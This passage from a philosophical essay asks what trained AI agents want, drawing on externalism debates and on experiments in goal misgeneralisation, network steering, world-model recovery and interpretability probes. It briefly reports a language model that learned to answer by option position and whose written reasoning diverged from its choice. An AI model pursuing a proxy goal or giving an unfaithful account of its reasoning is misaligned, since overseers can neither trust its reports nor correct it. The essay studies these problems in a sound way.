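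The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes picking up a coin by bumping into it on the way. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in new surroundings keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example.

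Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead probably comes from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent had passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it.

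Koch and colleagues also trained separate agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test, and even 2% made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same improvement in agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, which went on to collect them anywhere in the level.

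*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general condition. Let $S$ be the set of conditions an agent meets in training, and let $\Pi_\sigma(U)$ be the set of policies that do best by the goal $U$ under condition $\sigma$. Training is ambiguous between two goals $U$ and $U'$ if

$$\Pi_\sigma(U) = \Pi_\sigma(U') \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S.$$

In ordinary CoinRun, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" meet this condition, since the same policy is best for both. Moving a few coins breaks the condition, because the best policy for getting the coin now goes to it wherever it is. When the condition holds, training may produce an agent that pursues $U'$ elsewhere, but the condition doesn't determine which of the two goals the agent will learn.

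What it learned depends on the network and the training method. Koch and colleagues suggest that their agent learned to go right because "move right" is a simpler rule than "find the coin". They also trained an agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, so that the gem's position gave no clue, then offered the agent a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. The reward didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from a bias in how such networks learn.

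Another experiment resembles the antelope example. An agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Koch and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. It had come to value collecting keys, an early step in the chain of events that led to reward.

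### What was it trained to want?

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, that closely resembles the CoinRun agent. Kimu like the sight of red, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. The climb keeps them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the taste for red spread only because of this protection. But if somebody planted a red flag among snorf, the kimu would go to it. Pietroski concludes that kimu want to see red and have no wants about snorf. Millikan instead accepts that the kimu's inner state represents a place with fewer snorf.

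A follower of Millikan could say that the CoinRun agent wants the coin and is bad at getting it. There is a case for this, because the coin triggered the reward in training. Without the coin, the agent would have earned nothing, whereas removing the wall would not have changed its score. But the agent never played levels with the coin or the wall removed. In the levels it did play, every update that strengthened its pursuit of the coin also strengthened its habit of going right. Pietroski's reading also better predicts what the agent will do next, which is usually why people ask what an agent wants.

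The CoinRun agent doesn't seem to want the coin and merely be mistaken about where it is. The hotel guest who wants cold water and scalds himself pulls his hand away, but the agent keeps jumping at the wall. If a desire for coins never affects how the agent responds to a visible coin, it is hard to distinguish from no desire for coins.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have found the same pattern. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and its stand-in require different behaviour. Agents that scored badly on such levels mostly did so because they were competently pursuing the stand-in, a goal that the training program never used. In a version of the chest game, the distinguishing levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was not collecting the extra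 ones to open chests, but perhaps for their own sake.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reproduces the coin experiment in a language model. The model earned reward for answering multiple-choice questions correctly, but the correct answer was always option A. Although the reward was accurate on every question, the model learned to choose by position. Its written reasoning also diverged from its choice, so a model's account of its reasoning may not reliably show which of two goals it has acquired.

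*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides more mixed evidence. A language-model agent moved around a grid in which a locked door blocked the way to its goal, and it fetched the key and unlocked the door every time. When the experimenters removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. How much this shows depends on how often the key lay on a route the agent would have taken anyway, so the experimenters also used a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. They concluded that such objects systematically influence the agent, but it doesn't follow that the agent wants keys.

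### What the weights can settle

The CoinRun network has no memory. It receives one picture of the game and returns a probability for each action. So anyone with a copy of its weights can draw a picture that never occurred in training, with the coin on the left and the wall on the right, and calculate what the network will do. When Koch and colleagues moved the coin, they left the network unchanged and observed behavior that its weights had already fixed.

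The weights also distinguish between more similar candidate goals. "Go right" and "go to the wall" had coincided in training too, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, though a goal of reaching the wall would have given it a reason to stop.

The network has a second output, called the critic, which estimates future reward and which the training program uses to improve the choice of actions. On 950 pictures, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, but the actions the network chose took the agent straight past it. Someone who inferred from the critic that the network's goal was to reach the wall would have predicted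 its behaviour wrongly.

Inspecting a network only on familiar inputs can also mislead. Jacob Hilton and colleagues earlier examined a CoinRun agent's internals and found a feature that seemed to detect coins and raise the critic's estimate. This suggested that the network valued coins, but the same agent ignored them when they were not at the end of the level.

The most detailed study of this kind is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. They then ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at some junction between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances, such as how far the cheese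 was from the junction, were enough to predict its choice 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the researchers allowed for the length of the path. They conclude that the network has more than one goal and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

Then they looked for the cheese inside the network. About halfway through, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 values, and in 11 of these grids the high values sat at the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used these 11 grids, they replaced the values with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely action at the junction changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%. The grids' effect on the network therefore depends mainly, though not entirely,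 on where the cheese is.

The researchers could also steer the network by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to 5.5. The network then often headed for the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese, though they couldn't send it everywhere. In small mazes without cheese, the average probability of each step towards the chosen square was 0.647 after this edit, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 grids. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

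Such work can show whether the cheese or the corner is driving the behaviour at a given moment. Any remaining uncertainty about that is ignorance of the internals, which more research on the same weights could remove. But the experiments can't show that the 11 grids represent cheese rather than anything that looks like the game's picture of cheese. Suppose a designer adds a decoy, drawn with the same pixels, that gives no reward. A network facing the decoy and one facing real cheese would be twin networks. People who agree on every number in the network could still disagree about what it wants. On a theory like Millikan's, it wants the real cheese, because only real cheese was rewarded in training. On one like Neander's, the decoy satisfies the want just as well.

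### Two kinds of water

In the decoy case, training involved only one of the two things. A harder example comes from an online discussion of a post by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher. In it, a system tries to make lots of watery-looking stuff and later discovers that such stuff can contain either of two kinds of hydrogen. Heavy water contains deuterium, a kind of hydrogen whose atoms have an extra neutron. It looks and pours like ordinary water, which naturally contains a trace of it. If nothing in training depended on the difference, the system has to extend its concept of water to a case the concept was never made for.

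The discussion describes several possible outcomes. Part of the system might treat one kind of water as the real thing while another part favours the other kind, so that the system keeps undoing its own work. The system might reflect, conclude that heavy water is what it really likes, and make nothing else. Or it might put 90% of its effort into one kind and 10% into the other.

An internalist can argue that there was already a fact about what the system wanted. Its weights determine how it responds to every input, including a chemistry textbook, so an inspector could give a copy the textbook and see what it concludes. If many copies read the material in different orders and all decided that both kinds count, it would be reasonable to say the system's goal had covered both kinds from the start.

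But a copy that reads first about nuclear reactors that use heavy water might end up wanting something different from a copy that reads first about drinking water. The weights determine what each copy ends up wanting, given what it reads, but they don't make either reading the right one to start with. If so, there was probably no fact, before the reading, about which kind the system wanted.

Agreement among the copies would not be conclusive either. Burge's patient would have kept calling the pain in his thigh arthritis if no doctor had corrected him, and he would still have been wrong. If whatever a system eventually settles on counts as what it wanted all along, it can never misunderstand its own goal. The disjunction problem therefore arises here too, with future decisions in place of past causes.

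Facts outside the system may not settle whether its goal includes heavy water. Its training samples were nearly all ordinary water, and heavy water is the same substance if we go by chemical elements but a different one if we also count neutrons. The samples fit both standards equally well. If the system learned its goal through the English word and defers to the people who use it, their usage might settle the question, though Ostertag found that even chemists don't all use the word in the same way. For a system with no such tie to a community, there may be no fact inside or outside it that gives an answer. Bergman compares the frog's indeterminacy to vagueness, and this case looks similar.

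One participant in the discussion suggests that the difference between changing a goal and finding out what it meant may be arbitrary, since a coherent agent's behaviour reflects only the product of its probabilities and utilities. The L/R equation could not separate belief from desire in that same product. The behaviour still matters to someone who was expecting drinking water. Engineers could prevent this surprise by including heavy water in a few training runs and scoring the system accordingly, just as a few displaced coins taught the CoinRun agents to go for the coin. This works only for distinctions that the engineers have thought of.

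## Can the network's own model of the world stand in for its environment?

Anyone with a copy of the CoinRun network's weights could have predicted that it would run past a displaced coin, without knowing anything about the network's history. Internalists can argue that an account of what a system wants only needs to support such predictions, so facts about its surroundings are unnecessary. They can add that a capable network probably contains a model of its surroundings, so even facts about the environment may be readable from its internals.

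### What duplicates have in common

The first argument develops Fodor's point that duplicates must share whatever explains their behaviour. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he states it in terms of causal powers, the effects that things can have in the same surroundings. Oscar gets H2O in his glass and his twin gets XYZ, but if they changed places, each would get what the other gets now. So they have the same causal powers, and Fodor concludes that psychology should treat them as being in the same state.

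Fodor gives an example of a change in surroundings that makes no causal difference. Suppose we call every particle an H-particle while his coin lies heads up, and a T-particle while it lies tails up. By turning the coin over, he changes every particle's kind. Physicists can ignore this change, because it doesn't affect what any particle can do. Fodor accepts sorting things by their relations if the relation affects what they can do. He thinks that living near XYZ instead of H2O makes no such difference to Oscar's twin.

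This argument fits twin networks better than it fits people. Engineers rely on two copies of a model responding the same way to the same input whenever they test one copy and deploy another. If somebody redirected the live email assistant to the simulator mid-conversation, it would carry on exactly as the test copy does.

Burge replied that psychologists don't sort mental states this way. In one of his examples, a person sees small dark marks that are nearly always shadows. In another possible world, light behaves differently, there are no such shadows, and cracks of the same size produce the same images. Burge thinks a theory of vision should say that the person's visual state represents a shadow in the first world and a crack in the second, because the theory is meant to explain how people see the things around them.

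In an example from Timothy Williamson, a burglar spends all night searching a house, at great risk, because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had merely believed this, because of a false tip that the diamond was under the bed, he might have looked there and gone home. Knowledge depends on the world as well as on what is in his head, yet it explains the long search better than belief does. An internalist can answer that each of the burglar's movements came from the state of his head and what he had just seen, so a step-by-step account doesn't need to mention knowledge.

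According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Chalmers also reply that our relations to distant objects are typically conceptual rather than causal. Oscar's history with H2O makes his want count as a want for H2O, but it doesn't make his arm move any differently.

Fodor is right that the two email assistants share a state that is enough to predict every word they write. To show that this state is also a goal, internalists have to say what its content is.

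### A function from surroundings to goals

Fodor first tried to specify the shared content by describing how things seem to the thinker. The shared content of "water is wet" would be that all the drinkable, transparent stuff one can sail on is wet. Critics objected that if this content has nothing to do with truth or reference, as Fodor also wanted, it is hard to see why it is content at all.

In 1987 he proposed instead that narrow content is a function which takes a context and returns a wide content. For the goal "keep the tank full of water", call the function $N$:

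$$N(\text{Earth}) = \text{the tank is full of H}_2\text{O}, \qquad N(\text{Twin Earth}) = \text{the tank is full of XYZ}.$$

Twin networks share $N$ but have different wide goals. If they permanently swapped places, each would come to have the other's current goal.

The L/R calculation produced a function of the same form. From the fixed policy $\pi$ and each environment's dynamics, it returned a difference in reward:

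$$F_\pi(A) = 1, \qquad F_\pi(B) = -1, \qquad F_\pi(C) = 2, \qquad \text{where } F_\pi = r(L) - r(R).$$

The network's internals fix $\pi$, so, given the rule that turns rewards into choices, they also fix the whole of $F_\pi$. Identical networks therefore have something goal-like in common, and anyone with the weights can compute it.

Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that a function of this kind isn't a content, since it has no truth conditions until somebody supplies a context. Likewise, $F_\pi$ isn't a goal, since nothing counts as satisfying it without a context. Fodor conceded that we can describe the twins' shared content only through the wide contents it leads to. He later gave up narrow content as unnecessary, in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994).

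Block also asked what must stay the same when we move a thinker from one context to another. For a network, the answer can be its internals, but it remains unclear which contexts count. Someone could wire the two buttons to a furnace, and $F_\pi$ would then return a preference about the temperature of a room the network has never interacted with. If every possible wiring counts, the function's output depends more on the wiring than on the network. Excluding the furnace because the network never trained with it makes the choice of contexts depend on the network's history again.

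### The clear liquid around here

Chalmers's account gives narrow content truth conditions of its own. He starts from scenarios, the ways the world might be that a thinker can't rule out by reasoning alone. Each scenario has a centre, which marks who the thinker is and when. The narrow content of a belief assigns true or false to each scenario. For example, the belief that the glass contains water is true in a scenario if the glass contains the same stuff as the lakes around the centre, whether that is H2O or XYZ. Oscar and his twin would judge all the scenarios alike, so they share this content.

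A rough English version of the network's goal is "keep the tank full of the clear, drinkable liquid around here". Unlike Fodor's function, this is something a state of affairs could satisfy. Both twins have the same goal in this sense, and each achieves it by filling its own tank with the local liquid. The network's internals fix this description, but which liquid fits it depends on where the network is.

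Critics doubt that such descriptions are available. Christian Nimtz argued that they face the familiar objections to the view that words refer by way of descriptions. Alex Byrne and James Pryor doubted that people know enough about a kind to pick it out. Chalmers replied that thinkers need not be able to state the description, as long as they could identify the kind after learning enough about the world. Other critics suspect that Twin Earth cases would affect "clear" and "drinkable" as well as "water", which would leave no neutral words for the description. Chalmers denies that such cases affect every word.

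The phrase "around here" raises another difficulty. Suppose engineers move a water-tank network from Earth to Twin Earth. If "here" means wherever the network is now, its goal is about XYZ as soon as it arrives. But many externalists judge that a new arrival is still thinking about H2O. Changing the description to "the liquid I learned about" would avoid this, but nothing would fit that description for a duplicate without the same past. So what the description refers to still depends on the network's past.

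Gabriel Segal goes further and rejects Putnam's verdict. He thinks that concepts such as Oscar's "water" can refer to many kinds of thing, and that Oscar and his twin have the same ordinary concept with the same content. On this view, both networks could satisfy their goal with either liquid, and no context would be needed. This is reasonable for some goals about kinds, but it is harder to apply to "get Anna to reply", because a person who wants to hear from Anna doesn't want to hear from just anyone who matches his idea of her.

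### The case against narrow content

In *Narrow Content* (2018), Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue that no content fixed by the head alone can serve the purposes for which philosophers want content, such as determining when a thought is true or explaining which inferences are rational. They accept that such narrow contents are easy to construct. For example, if someone assigned the same content to every thought, internal duplicates would trivially share it.

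The first problem concerns truth. Suppose that Oscar and his twin each look at a glass and think "that's water", and that both glasses contain H2O because a spaceship delivered some to Twin Earth. On the externalist's account, Oscar is right and his twin is wrong, so no content they share can be simply true or false. Internalists usually respond that the shared content is true relative to a thinker and a time, which Chalmers's centre specifies.

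Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne answer this with a thinker called Mirror Man, whose body and brain are perfectly symmetrical. He stands between two objects that look the same, and each half of his brain produces a thought about the object on its own side. The two thoughts are duplicates and belong to the same thinker at the same time, but one can be true and the other false if the objects differ in a way he can't see. Specifying the thinker and the time therefore doesn't settle whether the shared content is true.

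Engineers could build something like Mirror Man. Imagine one system with two identical halves, each exchanging messages with its own correspondent. One correspondent is a person and the other is a simulator, but the messages they send match word for word. Each half has the goal that the person it is writing to should reply. The system then achieves its goal on one thread and fails on the other, although nothing inside it distinguishes the two.

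An internalist can mark more than the thinker and the time. Chalmers considered a similar case, David Austin's example of a man who looks at two identical red spots through two separate tubes, and suggested that the centre could also mark an experience. For the email system, we would mark a thread. This restores a definite answer for each half, and I think it is a fair repair, though it shows how little the description can determine unless something ties it to a particular part of the world.

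Internalists can also ask less of narrow content. Perhaps it only has to explain why duplicates behave alike, so it needn't settle what is true. That position is modest and defensible, but it isn't enough on its own to explain what a network is trying to bring about.

### Three ways to write the goal down

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, faces these problems in practice. He proposes "thought logging", in which researchers build a system that keeps a running list of another AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

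Chalmers builds on David Lewis's 1974 problem of "radical interpretation". Lewis asked what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the facts about him as a physical system. Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones, including a network's structure, weights and activations, its inputs and outputs, and its history, plus any environmental facts that matter. So his starting point already contains more than the internals.

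He considers externalism as an objection to the project and offers three ways to accommodate it:

- The interpreter could take environmental facts as input. The log for the water-tank network on Earth would then read "Goal: the tank is full of H2O". Chalmers notes that it may not be clear in advance how to specify the environment, and that some of the facts may be unknown.
- The interpreter could record narrow content only, and write "Goal: the tank is full of the clear liquid around here". He thinks this may be enough for many of the purposes of interpretability.
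- The interpreter could mix the two, using environmental facts where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere. In his view, replacing "water" with "the clear liquid around here" usually loses little explanatory power.

Any of these would work for the chess log with almost no change, since winning at chess depends so little on the surroundings. For water, the descriptive entry works well if the reader knows where the network is. An engineer on Earth who didn't know the log came from Twin Earth would picture the wrong liquid. For Anna, the narrow entry might be "Goal: the person on this thread replies", which is the same for the live copy and the test copy. A reader could use it to predict both copies' emails, but not to tell whether a real person was about to receive them.

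### How to extract a model of the world

If the interpreter needs facts about the environment, it would help if the network already contained them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, meaning an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$. They also prove that the model can be recovered from the agent's policy alone.

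The environment has a finite number of states, and its dynamics don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and sees which state it is in. The agent's goal and what has happened so far determine its action. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its depth is the number of simple goals in it. An agent may also receive an either-or goal, which it can satisfy by achieving any one of the alternatives.

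For goals up to depth $n$, the agent need only succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. In environment C, the faulty controls make button 1 lead to L three times in four. Suppose that the agent can now walk back and press again. The experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press button 1 first and then reach L at most $k$ times in ten further tries with button 1, or it can press button 2 first and then reach L more than $k$ times in ten tries with button 1. The first press only shows which option the agent has chosen.

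A competent agent picks the likelier half. With $k = 7$, the chance of at most 7 successes is 47%, so it presses button 2. With $k = 8$, the chance of at most 8 is 76%, so it presses button 1. The switch happens at 8, and the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{8 - \tfrac12}{10} = 0.75.$$

The exact match is luck, because with ten tries the estimates come in steps of 0.1. More tries give a finer estimate. If the agent is imperfect, it may switch a little too early or too late, and the error then satisfies

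$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, suppose an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101. Its policy determines a probability of 0.75 to within about 0.065. For a rare event with probability 0.001, the permitted error is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. So an agent can meet the conditions and still be badly wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach at its next step, nobody can recover anything about the dynamics from its policy.

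They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training ten agents at each of several amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with 500 steps and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. With only 500 steps, the error stayed at about 0.155 however deep the goals were, presumably because the agents had learned the environment badly. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the recovery still worked well on average.

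These agents were built with an explicit world model, though the recovery procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore tests the procedure and doesn't show that networks trained without an explicit model develop one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the conditions, so the result also covers agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't see which state they are in, provided the failure rate is below one half. It also shows that, for agents whose choices aren't random, either-or goals with two options are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

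### Reading a goal off the model

This result offers internalists a way to separate belief from desire, which they lacked in the L/R case. The choice probabilities there fixed only the product of a belief term and a desire term, $(\hat p - \hat q)(r(L) - r(R)) = 1$. If the network had also learned to follow instructions in a richer version of its environment, an inspector could give a copy the bets described above and estimate $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ from its first moves. Each bet needs only a first move, so the inspector would not have to connect the copy to any buttons.

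If the answers were $\hat p = 1$ and $\hat q = 0$, the desire term would be 1, and the network would want L. It would also want L in environment B, where it would be wrong about its controls. The inspector could conclude this without examining the wiring or knowing where the network trained.

The original theorem doesn't quite support this, because it assumes that the agent is competent, and whether an agent is competent depends on the environment. But Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes instead that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, whether or not the model is accurate. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same error bound. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the agent already has a model.

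The inspector also has to know which goals the agent is pursuing during the test. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from an environment and a policy. Richens and colleagues present their procedure as the remaining case, which derives the environment from a goal and a policy. An inspector who has only the policy therefore lacks both the goal and the environment. Instructing the agent can supply the goal if the agent pursues its instructions and uses the same model when it pursues goals of its own, but the theorem guarantees neither. The inspector can't use this method on the original L/R network, which makes a single choice and takes no instructions.

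Even a perfectly recovered model leaves open what its states stand for. Suppose the model has two end states, 1 and 2, and represents button 1 as leading to state 1 and button 2 as leading to state 2. If state 1 stands for L, the model is accurate in environment A and wrong in B. If state 1 stands for R, it is accurate in B and wrong in A. The network prefers state 1, so it wants L on the first reading and R on the second. We can't say whether the network is mistaken in B until we decide what state 1 stands for.

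Observations help if the network can see where it ends up. If L is blue and R is yellow, and state 1 goes with seeing blue, we have good reason to identify state 1 with L. But two things may still look the same to the network, as with the decoy cheese. We can learn from the network's model what the network expects to follow from its actions, but something other than the model has to link it to one set of things rather than another that would produce the same observations.

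Cifuentes makes a related observation about his own proof, which covers even an environment where every state looks the same. Even there, an agent has to know the real probabilities of the world's dynamics to choose well between goals, because the goals concern the real states. It may achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals concerned only observations, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. The theorem therefore guarantees a model of the world only for agents that do well at goals about the world, and someone has to look at the world to check that they do.

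### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, named this gap in *The Pointers Problem*. He was writing about how an AI system might learn human values, but his argument applies equally to an inspector who wants to learn a network's goals.

He starts from the claim that people care about latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes. The brain infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches the eyes, and people mostly care about those things rather than the light itself. They also care about how things really are, not just how they seem. Somebody may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if he will never find out. Formally, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, where $X$ stands for the variables in its model. It can only compute the expectation, but it cares about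 $u(X)$ itself.

But the variables in $X$ belong to the agent's model, and may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be content with merely thinking that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system that wanted to help her should do. So the problem is to say which features of the world, if any, correspond to the variables in the model, and what "correspond" means.

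An inspector trying to find out what the email assistant wants could recover both copies' models of the world perfectly and find the same variable for Anna in each, with the same links to other variables. But only the live copy's variable corresponds to a real person.

Wentworth thinks the problem can be solved for some variables. The concept of a tree corresponds to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Examining one tree teaches you about others, and an alien with a very different model of the world could discover the same regularity. This suggests a way to link a model to the world without looking at the model's history, by searching for the patterns that best match its structure. The method should work well for trees, which are hard to confuse with anything else. It is less promising for water, because the thought experiment assumes that H2O and XYZ follow the same everyday patterns,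 and it doesn't work at all for choosing between a woman and a simulator that sends the same messages.

Watching the agent's choices can't replace the link to its environment either. A person may care about the happiness of strangers she will never affect, and her behaviour will never show this. Her behaviour also depends on her estimates, so it doesn't reveal what she would count as an error in them.

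A comment on Wentworth's post argues against imposing any general method of matching models to the world. According to the comment, people have plenty of practice at discovering that things they valued don't exist, and the right way to handle ghosts is whatever way the person concerned would endorse on reflection. An internalist should welcome this, since a person's dispositions to reflect are in her head. But the proposal settles only how she would revise her values after learning that there were no ghosts. The test copy never learns that its Anna isn't real, because it receives exactly the messages a real Anna would send.

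### What happens when the model is replaced

Even if someone has linked every variable in an agent's model to the world, the agent may replace that model with a better one. If its goal is a function of the states in the old model, the goal may no longer be defined. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where an agent's ontology is the set of states and things that its model contains.

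A goal defined in terms of a world model can change when the model is replaced, even if the goal's own code stays the same. Suppose a warehouse robot stores its goal as "maximise the number in slot 17", and slot 17 of its world model holds the number of parcels on the shelf. Engineers then install an improved model in which slot 17 holds the battery's temperature. The goal file is unchanged, but the robot now tries to heat its battery. Within a single trained network, the goal and the model aren't separate files, so such an abrupt change is less likely, though further training can still change what a given activation responds to.

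De Blanc's approach was to look for a translation between the old model and the new one, chosen so that their predictions agree as closely as possible. The translation needn't be exact. If $\phi(s \mid t)$ is the probability that state $t$ of the new model corresponds to state $s$ of the old one, the agent can give the new state the utility

$$U'(t) = \sum_s \phi(s \mid t)\, U(s).$$

Suppose the robot's old map had only two places, the aisle with utility 0 and the shelf with utility 1. The new map is finer, and one of its squares lies half in each. The translation gives this square a utility of 0.5, which seems reasonable. Averaging is less obviously reasonable when the new model divides something that matters. If a robot built to protect people learns that some of the "people" in its old model were mannequins, and can now tell them apart, it would be strange for it to protect each figure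 at half strength.

A translation based on predictions can also fail to be unique. If the left and right ends of a corridor behave alike, swapping them fits the old model's predictions as well as leaving them alone, so an agent that wanted the left end might come to want the right one. Observations that differ between the ends rule out the swap, as they did for the blue and yellow cells.

The translation is between two models, both of which can be inside the agent. The live and test copies of the email assistant receive the same text, so if they revised their models of Anna in this way, they would end up with the same improved model, even though she exists for only one of them.

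## What do methods for reading internals already take from outside the network?

The two email assistants match in every internal number, but researchers who study a network's internals rarely work from those numbers alone. Their tools also use information from outside the network, such as the table that turns words into numbers, which is easy to miss because it arrives in the same download as the weights.

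A language model never receives words. A separate program splits the text into tokens, looks up each token's number in a table, and passes on the numbers. The network gives every number in the table a score for how likely it is to come next, and the program turns the chosen number back into text. Suppose that "left" is number 17 and "right" is number 42, and that somebody swaps these two entries for both input and output. Write $g(x)$ for the text that the original system returns when it is given the text $x$, and $\sigma(x)$ for $x$ with every "left" and "right" exchanged. The altered system then returns

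$$g'(x) = \sigma(g(\sigma(x))).$$

The weights are unchanged, but they now process a different language, spelled like English except that "left" means right. If a user asks which hand most people write with, the original system answers "right" and the altered one answers "left", which is wrong in English but correct in the other language. In many conversations the input and output swaps cancel out, so a user who asks the altered system to repeat "turn left" gets "turn left" back.

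Someone who had the weights but not the table could still find that numbers 17 and 42 turn up in similar places and behave like opposites. She could also find that they differ in which other numbers appear near them, because "right" can mean correct and "left" is the past tense of "leave". If she then got the rest of the table, she could spot the swap, since "left" is unlikely to fit the gap in "human ___s".

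She could not find out how the swap happened. Engineers may have trained the network on ordinary English and swapped the entries afterwards, or they may have used the swapped table from the start, on text by people who use the two words the other way round. The training program would have received the same sequence of numbers in both cases, so with the same starting weights it would have produced the same network.

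Knowing the table wouldn't fully determine what a network wants either. On a planet that was an exact mirror image of Earth, people would write the same sentences as we do, at least until their physicists studied certain radioactive decays that don't obey mirror symmetry. Most of them would write with the hand they called "right", which we would call the left. A network trained there to keep to the left side of the road would have the same weights as one trained here, but it would want to keep to the side we call the right.

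### Information and use

Chalmers observes that most philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content rely on two kinds of principle. According to information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, so if a unit becomes active when the input is a picture of a cat, that is evidence that it represents cats. According to use principles, a state represents whatever it directs further processing and behaviour towards, so it is also evidence if increasing the unit's activation makes the network talk about cats or look for them.

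Both kinds of principle, information and use, depend on the world outside the network. A correlation holds only under some conditions, and theorists disagree about whether the relevant conditions are those of evolution, training or the present. For desires, the classic use principle is that a system desires $p$ roughly when it acts in ways that would bring about $p$ if its beliefs were true. An action's effects depend on the environment's dynamics, as they did for the L/R network. Chalmers adds that few philosophers now expect either kind of principle to be enough alone. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. Use principles handle those ideas better but often leave several interpretations possible.

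The main methods for reading internals apply one or both of these principles, usually without mentioning them.

| Method | Principle it mostly relies on | What researchers supply from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Information | Examples with correct labels |
| Sparse autoencoders | Information, with use as a check | A collection of inputs, and a judgement about what the strongest ones have in common |
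| Interventions on activations | Use | Prompts about known facts, and a vocabulary for reading the changed output |
| Weight-only analysis | Use | A vocabulary, an earlier version of the network, or other networks with known faults |

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict some fact from a network's activations. Chalmers describes a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations whether, for example, there was a black tile on square e4. To check that the network used this information, they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, and the network's next moves suited the altered board. The researchers could label the examples because they knew the rules and could work out where every tile was. Chalmers points out that such labels are much harder to get outside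 games and miniature worlds.

The choice of labels also affects the result. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Othello probes give very different results when researchers classify the board in terms of "my turn" and "your turn" instead of black and white. They raise a similar problem for probes meant to find a representation of truth. A researcher feeds a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", labels them true or false, and looks for a direction in the activations that separates the two groups. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later probes did better, but in most datasets "true" and "widely believed by experts" apply to nearly the same sentences. The problem is the same as with the coin and the wall, but here the ambiguity is in the data used to train the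 probe.

Interventions rely on use, meaning how a network's internal states affect what it does. In the best-known case that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped giving that answer, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. Certain activations in the middle layers mattered most. After the researchers retrained that part of the model to answer "Rome", it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name, so they had changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

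### The part played by the dataset

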